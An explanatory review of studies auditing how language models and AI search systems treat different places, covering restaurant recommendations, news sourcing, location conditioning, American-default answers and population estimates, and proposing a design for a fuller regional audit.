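Chen and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each neighbourhood feature relates to the rate of unmatched names, holding the other features constant. The rate was lower where restaurants had more visitors and Yelp reviews, which fits the earlier evidence on prominence. It was also lower where more residents had degrees, but about 4.4 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in household income.

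This reverses the country-level pattern, in which models made larger errors about poorer countries. The team suggests that affluent, walkable neighbourhoods have more private or niche restaurants that locals know well but few people discuss online.

The audit suggests that richer neighbourhoods have higher rates of unmatched names than others with similar education, footfall and reviews, but it doesn't show that people asking about rich neighbourhoods get worse answers overall. Income and education usually rise together, and each standard deviation in the share of graduates went with 5.3 points fewer unmatched names. A neighbourhood one standard deviation above average on both would be expected to have a rate about 1 point lower than average. Income had no clear relation to the share of venues never named.

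### Missing knowledge or selective attention

A model might leave out a restaurant because it has no information about it. Chen and colleagues call this an epistemic failure, and better local data should fix it. A model might also have the information and still favour other restaurants. They call this an allocative failure, and fixing it would mean changing how the model chooses.

The second run was meant to separate invention from omission. Given 100 real venues, the models invented almost nothing, but on average they still never chose 41.5% of the venues in a list. The team concludes that invention comes from missing knowledge and omission largely from selective attention.

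The first run supports only weak conclusions about omission, because each reply names at most ten venues. If 10,000 food venues lie within 5 kilometres, as may be true in parts of Manhattan, 320 replies can name at most 3,200 of them, and at least 68% must go unnamed however much the model knows. The share never named did rise with the number of venues in the area, by about 5 percentage points for each standard deviation. The circles also overlap. San Francisco has about 120 square kilometres of land, and the audit drew 42 circles there of 79 square kilometres each, so a restaurant that never appears in replies about one neighbourhood may appear in replies about the next.

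In the second run, the models left venues out because they clearly preferred others, not because of the limit of ten. Each model made 3,200 choices from 100 venues, so random choices would have left out practically none. But a recommender that gave everyone the same ten best restaurants would leave out 90%. The models chose 58.5% of the venues, enough to fill almost six lists without repeats, for users whose profiles don't mention what they like to eat. Without a standard for how many venues ought to appear, it is hard to call leaving out 41.5% a failure.

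The second run doesn't fully remove the effect of missing knowledge either. The list gave only names and addresses, with no cuisine, price or rating, so a model still had to rely on what it had stored about each venue. A model that picked the names it recognised would make much the same choices as the models tested. The odds that a model chose a venue rose by 39% for each standard deviation increase in the venue's number of Yelp reviews, but by only 2% for each standard deviation increase in its rating.

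All five models skipped the same 18.8% of the venues, compared with the 2.0% expected if they had skipped venues independently. Shared training text could cause this, but so could the makeup of the lists, which were drawn from all food venues, including coffee shops. Any sensible chooser asked for restaurants would skip many of the same ones.

A follow-up could test the two explanations by asking the model what kind of food each venue serves and comparing its accuracy on the chosen and omitted venues. If accuracy was equal, selective attention would be the better explanation. If the model knew much less about the omitted venues, missing knowledge would explain most of the problem. The tester could also add each venue's cuisine and price to the list and check whether the model still omitted the same venues.

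The user's profile also changed which restaurants the models recommended. From the same 100 venues, they gave the richest profiles restaurants where people spend more than twice as much per transaction as at those they gave the poorest. Part of this is sensible, since richer people can afford more. To see whether budget explained the whole gap, the team repeated the test with GPT-4o mini and told it that every user had the same budget, for example $45 a person in Boston. The richest profiles still got restaurants that cost about $13 more. People rarely state their income when they ask for a restaurant, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

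### A full list of venues in Bali

A second audit, Pitenin's *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), tested systems closer to the ones people use. Pitenin listed 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in two parts of Bali, Canggu and Ubud. He then asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, all with web search on, 96 questions, such as where to find a quiet café with good wifi. His company, Norly, sells tools that make restaurants more visible to AI systems, so it has an interest in showing that many are not visible. He published his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main data, and one result went against a factor the study was partly designed to confirm.

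The systems gave 2,208 answers with 9,791 recommendations, which covered 689 venues. The other 85.6% of venues never appeared. Among venues with at least 50 Google ratings, 72.6% were missing. The same number of recommendations made at random would have missed about 13% of venues, so the limited number of recommendations explains only a small part of why so many never appeared.

Recommended venues had more information about them online. The odds of a recommendation were 1.9 times as high for venues with their own website and 1.5 times as high for those with listed prices, and they rose with the number of reviews. Star ratings had no detectable association with whether a venue appeared, but better-rated venues were more likely to come first in an answer. These associations may not be causal, since a well-run café may have both a website and a good reputation for other reasons. Even so, they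 suggest that a system first finds venues and then ranks them by quality, which makes it hard to tell whether an omitted venue was unknown to the system or known but passed over.

Pitenin also looked into the names that didn't match his list, which at first were 19.7% of all mentions:

- 38.4% of them were other names for venues on the list, such as nicknames and old names.
- 3.8% were venues that had closed for good, which the systems recommended 93 times.
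- 2.4% were real venues outside the two areas.
- The rest could not be settled, apart from one name that was probably invented and came up ten times.

The invention rate in Bali is therefore at least 0.08% of mentions and at most about 12%, the share that stayed unmatched after the corrections. These systems searched the web, unlike most in the American audit, so the two audits' rates aren't comparable. But the Bali result shows that automatic matching can miss many real venues, so some of the unmatched names in the American audit are probably real restaurants too.

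The list of venues came from Google and was incomplete. Pitenin used its overlap with a separate Foursquare list to estimate that the two areas have about 9,400 food businesses of every kind, many of them small food stalls. If the systems never recommend the unlisted ones, more than 92% of the market never appears in their recommendations.

The same question also produced different answers each time. Two answers from the same system shared between 22% (Claude) and 45% (Gemini) of the venues named in either. Answers collected two weeks apart differed by about as much, so the cause was chance, not a change in the systems. The American audit set its models to give the same reply every time, which makes its results reproducible, but a user who asks twice would probably see more venues than the audit recorded.

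### Where the news comes from

An audit can also check whose reporting a system uses when people ask about events in their own country. For *Web search in Latin America* (2026), Kerche, Hafner and colleagues collected 1,901 news events from April and May 2025 in nine countries, including Brazil and Haiti. They turned each event into a question and sent it to three search engines and four language models with web search, making 49,207 requests in all. They then identified the country of each news site that the systems cited or retrieved.

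The audit varied the user's location and language. A local asks from the country concerned in its main language, and a tourist asks from that country in English. A diaspora user asks from the United States in the country's main language, and a foreigner asks from the United States in English.

For local users, 41.3% of the news sites from the search engines were domestic, and all four models gave a smaller share. The table shows how many percentage points each model was above or below the average search engine. An asterisk marks differences that could be due to chance.

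| Model | Local | Diaspora | Tourist | Foreigner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −3.6 | +1.5* | +5.9 | +3.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −9.2 | −4.1 | +1.0* | −0.4* |
| Grok 3 | −9.5 | +2.1 | −7.6 | −2.3 |
| Perplexity Sonar | −11.6 | −1.5 | −3.7 | +1.8 |

Only the column for local users shows a consistent pattern. These users matter most here because they are asking about their own country in their own language. The gap also adds to one that the search engines already have. Brazil and Argentina were the only countries where domestic sites made up more than half of the news sources on average, and the domestic share generally rose with the number of websites registered in a country.

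The team also measured how many different outlets each system drew on. When the team compared events within one country, every model drew on fewer outlets than the search engines did for questions in English. For local users, Grok and Claude drew on more outlets than Google did, while GPT-4o mini and Perplexity drew on fewer.

The models are old, and Kerche and colleagues did not check whether the answers were right. A foreign source can be accurate, and for some events it is the natural one. For example, Grok used mostly American outlets to answer a question about an American veteran whom Venezuela had released. But the choice of events doesn't explain why the models used fewer domestic sources than the search engines, which received the same questions.

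Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, checked whether chatbots' answers were correct. Over 14 days in February 2026, they wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from each day's BBC reporting in six services, including Hindi, Arabic and Turkish, and put them to six chatbots with search on. Accuracy was 89 to 91% for five of the services and 79% for Hindi, and every chatbot scored lowest on Hindi. When answering in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

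More than 70% of errors came from finding the wrong source or none. When a chatbot found the right article, it nearly always gave the right answer. This suggests the Hindi gap comes mostly from search rather than weak Hindi. But each question asks for a detail from one BBC article, so a chatbot that gave a different but correct figure from another outlet would be marked wrong. The BBC is also easy for search engines to find, so the chatbots would probably do worse on reporting by smaller local outlets.

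*Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) reports a similar tilt in health information. In smaller countries, Google's AI summaries often cited American and international institutions more than national ones. The share of local sources depended on whether people asked in English or in the country's main language.

### The location in the prompt

Many products automatically add the user's location to the prompt. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) tested how this affects replies to requests unrelated to place, such as one for a metaphor about time. They gave five models a location in each of 193 countries and counted the replies that named the user's country.

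When the prompt gave no location, almost no replies named the user's country (0.04% at most). Llama 3.1 8B named it in 31.7% of replies when the location was in both the hidden instructions and a short user profile. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named it in 3.8% to 16.0% of replies, depending on where the location appeared. When a user in Kiribati asked for a metaphor about time, a Qwen model replied that time is a tide in Kiribati.

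The effect was strongest for countries in Oceania and generally weakest for those in Asia, and it had no clear link to a country's wealth. The true rates may be higher, because the program searched for the country's name and would miss a reply that mentioned only its capital.

Col and Chan also report that setting the location to "Unknown" raised the rate for Llama to as much as 2.9%. For this test, the program counted replies that contained the word "Unknown". Some replies clearly used it as a place name, as in "the kingdom of Unknown", but the word also appears in ordinary writing, so this is weaker evidence.

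The study shows that telling a model the user's location changes its replies even when the question doesn't call for it. An auditor who tests a bare model without a location may therefore get different answers from the ones users see. However, mentioning Kiribati in a metaphor is not a mistake, and the study didn't test whether models know places better when they are told where the user is.

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *Location, Location, Generation*, found that the effect of location also depends on the system. In October 2026 they sent 300 questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through their APIs, in 31,200 requests. ChatGPT's answers followed the location declared in the request, down to the city, regardless of where the internet connection was. Gemini's answers followed the location of the connection, but only down to the country, regardless of the declared location. When asked which store has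 the cheapest groceries, Gemini recommended Aldi, Lidl and Tesco over a British connection and No Frills, Walmart and Food Basics over a Canadian one.

A tester who wants to compare cities must therefore set the location differently for each system. A tester who sets only the declared location to Nairobi will test ChatGPT there, but will test Gemini in the country where the tester's own computer is. The tester must also repeat identical requests, or they would attribute all of the difference between answers to location. When ChatGPT was asked for something nearby, two identical requests shared only 23% of the businesses it recommended, and two requests from different locations shared 4%.

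### When no country is named

If a request gives no location, the system has to assume one or ask. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT asked for a ZIP code or city in 63% of its answers to questions such as "best plumber near me". ZIP codes are American, and when ChatGPT searched without asking, its sources were much more similar to those it used for American cities than to those it used for other countries.

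Mor-Lan and colleagues measured this default with their 44 country-dependent questions. For questions in the 11 languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of replies. It would have appeared in 26% by their estimate of chance, because the American answer is sometimes also the local one. They sorted the replies that used the American answer by how they used it. Apart from replies in which it was correct by coincidence, there were three main types:

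- In 17.5% of replies, the model gave the right local answer and added the American one. Asked in Korean for an international phone code, one model listed those of Korea, the United States and Japan.
- In 8.7%, several local answers were valid and the model chose the one that matched the American answer. Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, one model gave 911, which is right in Mexico and wrong in Spain.
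- In 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one. Asked in French when the constitution was signed, one model gave the date of the US Constitution.

The three types affect users very differently. Someone in Seoul who sees three phone codes can pick the right one, but a French student who gets the date of the US Constitution has a wrong answer. For most purposes, 6.5% is a better measure of harm than 50%, though some of the 8.7% would mislead people too.

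The measure also depends on how many answers a model lists. The chance figure assumes one answer, so a model that lists several is more likely to include the American one even if it has no preference for it. This probably explains part of why models gave more American answers after chatbot training. The trained versions also listed more answers, and the American bias rose more where that number rose more (a correlation of 0.95). But a preference must also play a part, since a Korean list of example phone codes could include any country.

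To remove the ambiguity, Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated the questions with the country stated and counted the errors in which a model still gave the American answer. Among models with more than 70% accuracy, American answers made up a larger share of the errors in the more accurate models. Defaulting to the American answer therefore seems to persist longer than other kinds of error as accuracy improves, although it affects fewer replies.

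Ordinary tests don't distinguish whether a model knows a local fact from whether it uses that fact when the question doesn't name the country. *MAPLE* (2026) tests the two separately with paired questions, such as which agency publishes census figures. One version names the country, and in the other the country appears only in the surrounding context. A model that gets the first version right and the second wrong knows the fact but fails to apply it.

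Recommendations have a similar tilt. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) reports that Gemini and GPT models favoured American companies and other entities by odds of around 7 to 1 or more, while the Chinese model DeepSeek had a weaker preference in the same direction. Some of this preference may be reasonable, since American companies lead many markets, but no record shows what the right share would be.

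### Travel advice and stories

In the earliest of these studies, *Richer Output for Richer Countries*, Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi (2024) asked five models for open-ended writing. They drew up to 25 towns and villages per country from GeoNames, in 190 countries, and requested travel advice and stories about these places. They collected more than 300,000 replies.

Travel advice for Sub-Saharan Africa scored 37 to 43% lower on uniqueness than advice for North America, depending on the model. Stories set in North America contained about twice as many place names. Hardship featured in 47% of the stories set in Sub-Saharan Africa and 20% of those set in North America. About 99% of all stories expressed some joy.

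The uniqueness score measures how rare the words in a reply are. Each word's value is the total number of replies divided by the number that contain it, and the score is the average value of all the words. With 8,000 travel replies, a word found in half of them has a value of 2, and a word found in one has a value of 8,000. A single word found in no other reply adds 40 to the score of a 200-word reply. For comparison, a story about a Lebanese town scored 24 and one about Marino, in Italy, scored 1,296.

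An invented village or a misspelt name is as rare as a real local dish, so both raise the score. Bhagat and colleagues did not check whether the places in the replies were real or relevant. They tried to measure how far each place was from the town in the question, but names like the Himalayas cover huge areas and many places share a name. If models invent more for poorly documented places, the true gap in useful detail is larger than the measured gap.

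The uniqueness of travel advice was more closely related to how often training text mentions a country (correlations of 0.45 to 0.53) than to the country's GDP per person (0.27 to 0.39). Hardship in stories was more closely related to GDP per person (−0.38 to −0.54) than to mentions (−0.13 to −0.20). So the amount of detail seems to depend mainly on how much people have written about a country, while the tone of a story seems to depend mainly on how rich the country is.

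Some of GPT-4's replies stated that a place was unfamiliar or wasn't a travel destination, and these replies were more common for poorer countries. The Llama 3 models almost never gave such replies. A traveller to a small town in Niger would get less information from GPT-4, but might be better off than with a confidently worded three-day plan that nobody had checked.

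## From place scores to claims about regions and populations

An auditor who finds that a model scores badly on the towns of a region may want to report that the system knows less about the people there. That claim goes well beyond the scores. It assumes that:

- the tested places are like the region's other places
- a model that knows little about the places also knows little about their residents
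- a wrong answer to one form of question means the model would fail if asked another way
- the product people use has the same weakness as the closed-book model
- later versions will have it too

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on what benchmark scores can support, notes that broader conclusions depend on more steps like these, each with its own conditions. If the five assumptions were independent and each 80% likely to hold, the chance that all five held would be about one in three. The claim about the region might still be true, but the place scores would be weak evidence for it.

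Reynolds (2026) explains in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that good evidence for every step is not enough if the steps don't connect. For example, one study might show that a bare model recalls few villages in Niger, and another that a health chatbot gives poor advice to people in Niamey, the capital. Both may be right, but the first doesn't explain the second, because the system, the people and the kind of answer all differ. Reynolds recommends checking that each step ends with the same system, population, conditions, outcome and period that the next one starts with. He cites companies that advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations because of how the tools were built. A later test found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

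### Who is missing from a list of places

Even if every settlement were on the list, some people would be badly represented, because a place list ties everyone to one named spot:

- Herders who move with the seasons may appear only through the village where they spend the winter, if at all.
- People who have fled a war may live in a camp that has no entry, or that counts as part of the nearest town. Questions about the town don't test what a model knows about them.
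- Members of a diaspora live in one region and may share a language, religion or history with another. A regional score counts them only where they live.
- Minorities in a famous city share its high score. A model can answer every question about London correctly and know little about the city's Somali residents.

The evidence about diasporas is limited. Aggarwal and colleagues told Mistral 7B, a small open model, that a person called Li Wei lived in Russia, but the model's answer was based on the cultural origin of the name. Although this is a single example from an old model, a test of Russian towns would not have revealed the error.

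The region may also lack agreed borders. In *Geo-Alignment of Vague Cognitive Regions*, Karimi, Janowicz and colleagues (2026) used language models to outline regions such as the Alps, the Sahara and Kashmir, and found some outlines more coherent and stable than others. A claim about "the people of the Sahara" therefore depends on which outline the auditor uses.

Extra questions about listed places solve none of these problems, just as they can't make up for villages missing from a gazetteer.

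### From places to the people who live there

No published study seems to score a model on both places and their residents and then correlate the two sets of scores.

The closest evidence is from Afolabi and colleagues, who found that Claude Opus 5 did far better on African capitals and landmarks than on national statistics, most of which describe residents' health and living conditions. The Nigerian questions show a similar split. The eight models averaged 59.8% on eleven questions about the statistical system, such as what an abbreviation stands for, and 8.6% on figures from the 2024 health survey. Those eleven were also the only questions without a numerical answer, so the gap could reflect difficulty with numbers as well as how well known the facts are.

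Other studies tested models on residents directly, though without also testing place recall:

- *Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?* (2026) had models predict how people move around, by neighbourhood, in four US metropolitan areas. The best model averaged 0.435 accuracy, against 0.580 for ordinary statistical models trained on local data. The language models' assumptions about how a neighbourhood's make-up affects movement often stayed the same from one city to the next.
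- In *Enhancing the Socioeconomic Understanding of Foundation Models with Urban Mobility* (2026), GPT-5.4 put the rich and poor parts of three cities in roughly the right places. But it gave neighbouring areas similar incomes and so missed many local differences.
- *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026) had a model invent answers to a US health survey, and used them to build an artificial population. Accuracy varied greatly between survey questions. Even where the invented answers matched the real survey well, the artificial population was not always accurate.

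The last result is an example of the problem Reynolds describes, in which a good score at one step doesn't carry over to the next. The three studies suggest that a model can be roughly right about what kind of people live in an area and still be wrong about a particular street or household.

Residents also differ from one another, and models seem to understate this. *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to describe 3,000 street scenes from around the world, first with no viewpoint and then from the viewpoint of each of seven regions. The descriptions with no viewpoint were closest to those written from the European and North American viewpoint. On 1,000 photographs from Britain and Ireland, asking for a British viewpoint brought the models' descriptions only slightly closer to those of local contributors. The contributors'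 texts were also far more varied, with an average distance from their common centre of 0.73, against 0.39 to 0.42 for the models. Some of that difference is expected, because many people wrote the human texts and one model wrote each machine set. Even so, prompting a model to answer as a resident is a poor substitute for asking residents.

### What a model can say when asked differently

*GeoLLM* (Manvi, Khanna and colleagues, 2023), a method for getting population and income estimates from language models, is the best-known demonstration that the form of a question matters. It asked models to rate the population density of a point from 0.0 to 9.9. One version of the prompt gave only the point's coordinates. The other added its address and the names, distances and directions of the ten nearest places, all from OpenStreetMap. For a point in midtown Manhattan, GPT-3.5 answered 5.2 from the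 coordinates and 9.0, the correct value, from the longer prompt.

The team first fine-tuned each model by training it further on 1,000 example points with known densities. The table shows r², the share of the variation in recorded density that the model's estimates account for.

| What the prompt contained | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, address and nearby places | 0.73 | 0.63 |
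| Address and nearby places | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Nearby places only | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Address only | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Coordinates only | 0.22 | 0.00 |

Coordinates added almost nothing once the prompt contained nearby place names. Some of the gain comes from the map data rather than the model, because those names are a clue to how built-up an area is. To allow for this, the team trained a conventional program on the same information, and it reached 0.34. Most of the difference between 0.34 and 0.73 must therefore come from what GPT-3.5 had already learned.

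All the figures in the table are for fine-tuned models, so they don't show how well a model would answer an ordinary user's question. In 2024, Manvi and colleagues reported that models without fine-tuning rarely answered these prompts. Adding three sentences that explained the task fixed this. Without fine-tuning, the best rank correlations with the record were 0.84 for population density and 0.85 for infant mortality. The models ranked places in roughly the right order, but they consistently overestimated some regions and underestimated others.

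*GeoGR^2* (2025), a later method, has a model revise its estimates over several rounds, guided by population density. Gemini 3 Flash's initial estimates still had severe geographic disparities, for example on infant mortality, and the revisions reduced them. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) concludes from GeoLLM that context matters more than coordinates. It also argues for supplying live data, because a model's stored knowledge goes out of date.

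A model may also hold information that its written answers don't show. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, asked small open models for statistics on US counties and European regions. For less common figures, such as the share of mortgages in arrears, the written answers clustered on a few values. A probe of the models' internal numbers did substantially better, often after training on only a few dozen known cases. For population, the written answers were as good as the probe's or better.

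In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts a model has never stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and showed each model the original passage, cut off just before the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could supply 95 to 98% of the facts. When asked ordinary questions without extended reasoning, the same models could not recall 25 to 33%. Popular and obscure facts differed by only a few points in how often models had stored them, but often by more than 25 points in recall. Across the 13 models tested, extended reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly.

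The definitions exaggerate the contrast between stored and known facts. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tasks, but as known only if it passed all four questions. If a model had an independent 80% chance of passing each task and question, it would have "stored" 96% of the facts and "known" 41%. The result still matters for place tests because it suggests that some regional gaps come from weak recall and would shrink with extended reasoning or a better prompt. It applies less to a village with no Wikipedia article, whose facts the model may never have stored.

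Even the label on an area can change a model's answer. Some census tracts in Cook County contain only one block group, the next smaller census unit, so both cover the same land. In *Same Place, Different Answer*, three models gave population estimates that were 17 to 29% lower when the prompt called the area a block group instead of a tract. The study also checked whether a model's estimates for all the block groups in a tract added up to its estimate for the tract. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the two figures differed by a median of 12%, while random variation between replies would explain about 5%. Auditors can run this check where official figures are missing, but it can't show that an estimate is right, since a model could be consistently wrong at both levels.

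### Search tools and new versions

Search almost removed the income gap in WorldBench but barely changed which neighbourhoods did worst in the restaurant audit. A closed-book gap is therefore weak evidence about a product that searches. An auditor making a claim about such a product can test it directly, and may then not need the closed-book result. Reynolds makes this point about local studies, which often replace the benchmark instead of extending it. The closed-book run can still help find the cause of a gap, because it shows whether the search tool or the model's memory is at fault.

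Claims about a model also go out of date. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines closed-book factual questions less often than Mythos 5, gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and has a slightly lower net score. If the extra right answers were mostly about well-documented countries and the extra wrong ones mostly about other countries, the gap between regions would have widened while the overall score hardly changed.

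### An early warning or a map of the web

There are good reasons to test places even though the link to residents is unproven. Manvi and colleagues argue that geography is a powerful way to look for bias because many aspects of human life have a recorded value for each location. The method includes everyone on Earth, and a tester can trace an error to the people who live in the area. A program can also turn thousands of gazetteer rows into questions in an afternoon, while learning what a system gets wrong about residents takes surveys or fieldwork.

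The opposing view is that such a test mostly measures what people have written on the web. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* reports that a model recalled facts in Russian almost perfectly once they appeared more than 1,000 times in its training text. Karimi and colleagues treat uneven results as a sign of how visible each region is in that text. Janowicz and colleagues ask whether a focus on recalling facts overlooks deeper questions of understanding. For example, knowing district capitals doesn't help a chatbot give someone in Chad the right procedure for registering a birth.

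Both views can be right, because a warning only has to point to places where closer testing would find problems, not measure usefulness directly. Suppose a system serves 20 of 100 regions badly, and a place test flags 16 of those 20 and 16 of the other 80. Half of the 32 flagged regions would be false alarms, but an auditor who examined only those 32 would find 16 of the 20 problems. The test would be good for screening but a poor basis for a public claim about any one region. Nobody yet knows the real rates, so it is too early to say that place recall works as a warning.

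### An audit that would test the link

An audit could test each of the five assumptions. The table gives a check for each one and the result that would count against it.

| Assumption | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tested places are like the rest | Draw places from a gazetteer, a local or official list, and a population grid | The gap changes greatly with the source |
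| Places stand for residents | Ask about each place and about its residents | Place scores don't predict resident scores |
| One form of question is enough | Ask with the name alone, then add the address and nearby places | The gap mostly disappears with more context |
| The bare model stands for the product | Ask the same questions closed-book and in the product | Search closes or reverses the gap |
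| The result lasts | Repeat a fixed, unpublished set of questions at each release | The gap changes by more than repeat runs of one version do |

A population grid divides the land into small squares and estimates how many people live in each. An auditor can sample squares with probability proportional to their population, then identify the settlement or neighbourhood each one covers. The sample can then include people whose village has no gazetteer entry.

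However, population grids can undercount rural people. In *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025) compared five grids with resettlement counts from 307 dam projects in 35 countries. The grids showed 53 to 84% fewer people in the flooded areas than the dam authorities had reported. The resettlement counts may include some people from just outside the flooded areas, which would make the shortfall look larger. Two thirds of the sites were in China, and the comparisons stopped at 2010, by which time the shortfall in one grid, WorldPop, had fallen to 32%. Láng-Ritter and colleagues think the main cause is incomplete censuses, which often miss remote communities and those affected by conflict. Paraguay's 2012 census, for example, may have missed a quarter of the population.

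Population grids can miss people in cities too. *How accurate are WorldPop-Global-Unconstrained gridded population data at the cell-level?* used a simulated population in urban Namibia and found that the grid substantially undercounted people in slums.

These errors would make a regional gap look smaller. Suppose a model is right about the home areas of 70% of urban residents and 20% of rural residents. A region that is 40% rural has a true score of 50%, and one that is 10% rural has a true score of 65%. If the grid misses half of the rural people in both regions, the scores become 57.5% and about 67%, and the gap shrinks from 15 points to 10. An auditor should report urban and rural scores separately and show how the total would change if the grid missed half of the rural people.

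The paired questions are the most important part, because they test the assumption with the least evidence behind it. For each place, three questions could ask for its province, its nearest large town and its river. Three more could ask what language its residents mainly speak, what work they usually do and where they go to give birth. The auditor would then correlate the two scores within each region. A correlation across regions would be less informative, because rich regions may score well on both for separate reasons.

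With the same 5% risk and 80% power as in the earlier calculations, about 85 places are enough to detect a correlation of 0.3. But a score based on three questions is rough, and luck in the scores weakens the correlation. If luck accounts for half the variation in each score, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.3. Asking more questions per place would reduce this effect, and the auditor should report both the raw correlation and the one corrected for luck.

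Four regions with 385 places each and six questions per place make 9,240 questions. Asking each question in two forms, in both closed-book and product runs, with three repeats of each, brings the total to about 111,000 replies per model. That is about a ninth of the queries in the restaurant audit. The audit should cover at least towns and villages, with the same number of possible answers for both, which doubles the total. The answer key is the expensive part, because survey records are of limited use for single villages. The Demographic and Health Surveys, a major source on poorer countries, shift each rural location by up to 10 kilometres to protect privacy, so someone would have to collect many of the answers about residents locally.

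An audit needs a separate sample for herders, displaced people, diasporas and urban minorities, drawn from a list of communities instead of places. Local organisations could help build the list and write the questions. Nobody has a complete list of communities, so the auditor should report these results community by community and not add them to the regional average.

### What laboratories and regulators report

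*Evaluation Cards* (2026) reviewed 52 studies that recommend how to evaluate AI systems. The studies differed on many points, including what "evaluation" covers, but agreed that communication and reporting are weak areas.

Anthropic's closed-book results for Mythos 5.1 show how the model's overall balance of right, wrong and declined answers has changed. An auditor would need the same three counts for each region, because overall counts don't reveal differences between regions, however large.

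The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to state each system's accuracy in its instructions for use and, where appropriate, its performance for the specific groups it is meant to serve. The data used to build and test such a system must take account of the geographical setting where it will operate, as far as its purpose requires. High-risk systems include those that dispatch ambulances, for which knowledge of places matters. Everyday questions to a general chatbot mostly fall outside this category. Even for a dispatch system, these provisions don't specify a test of place knowledge or a score for each district, so the provider would have to decide whether regional accuracy was relevant.
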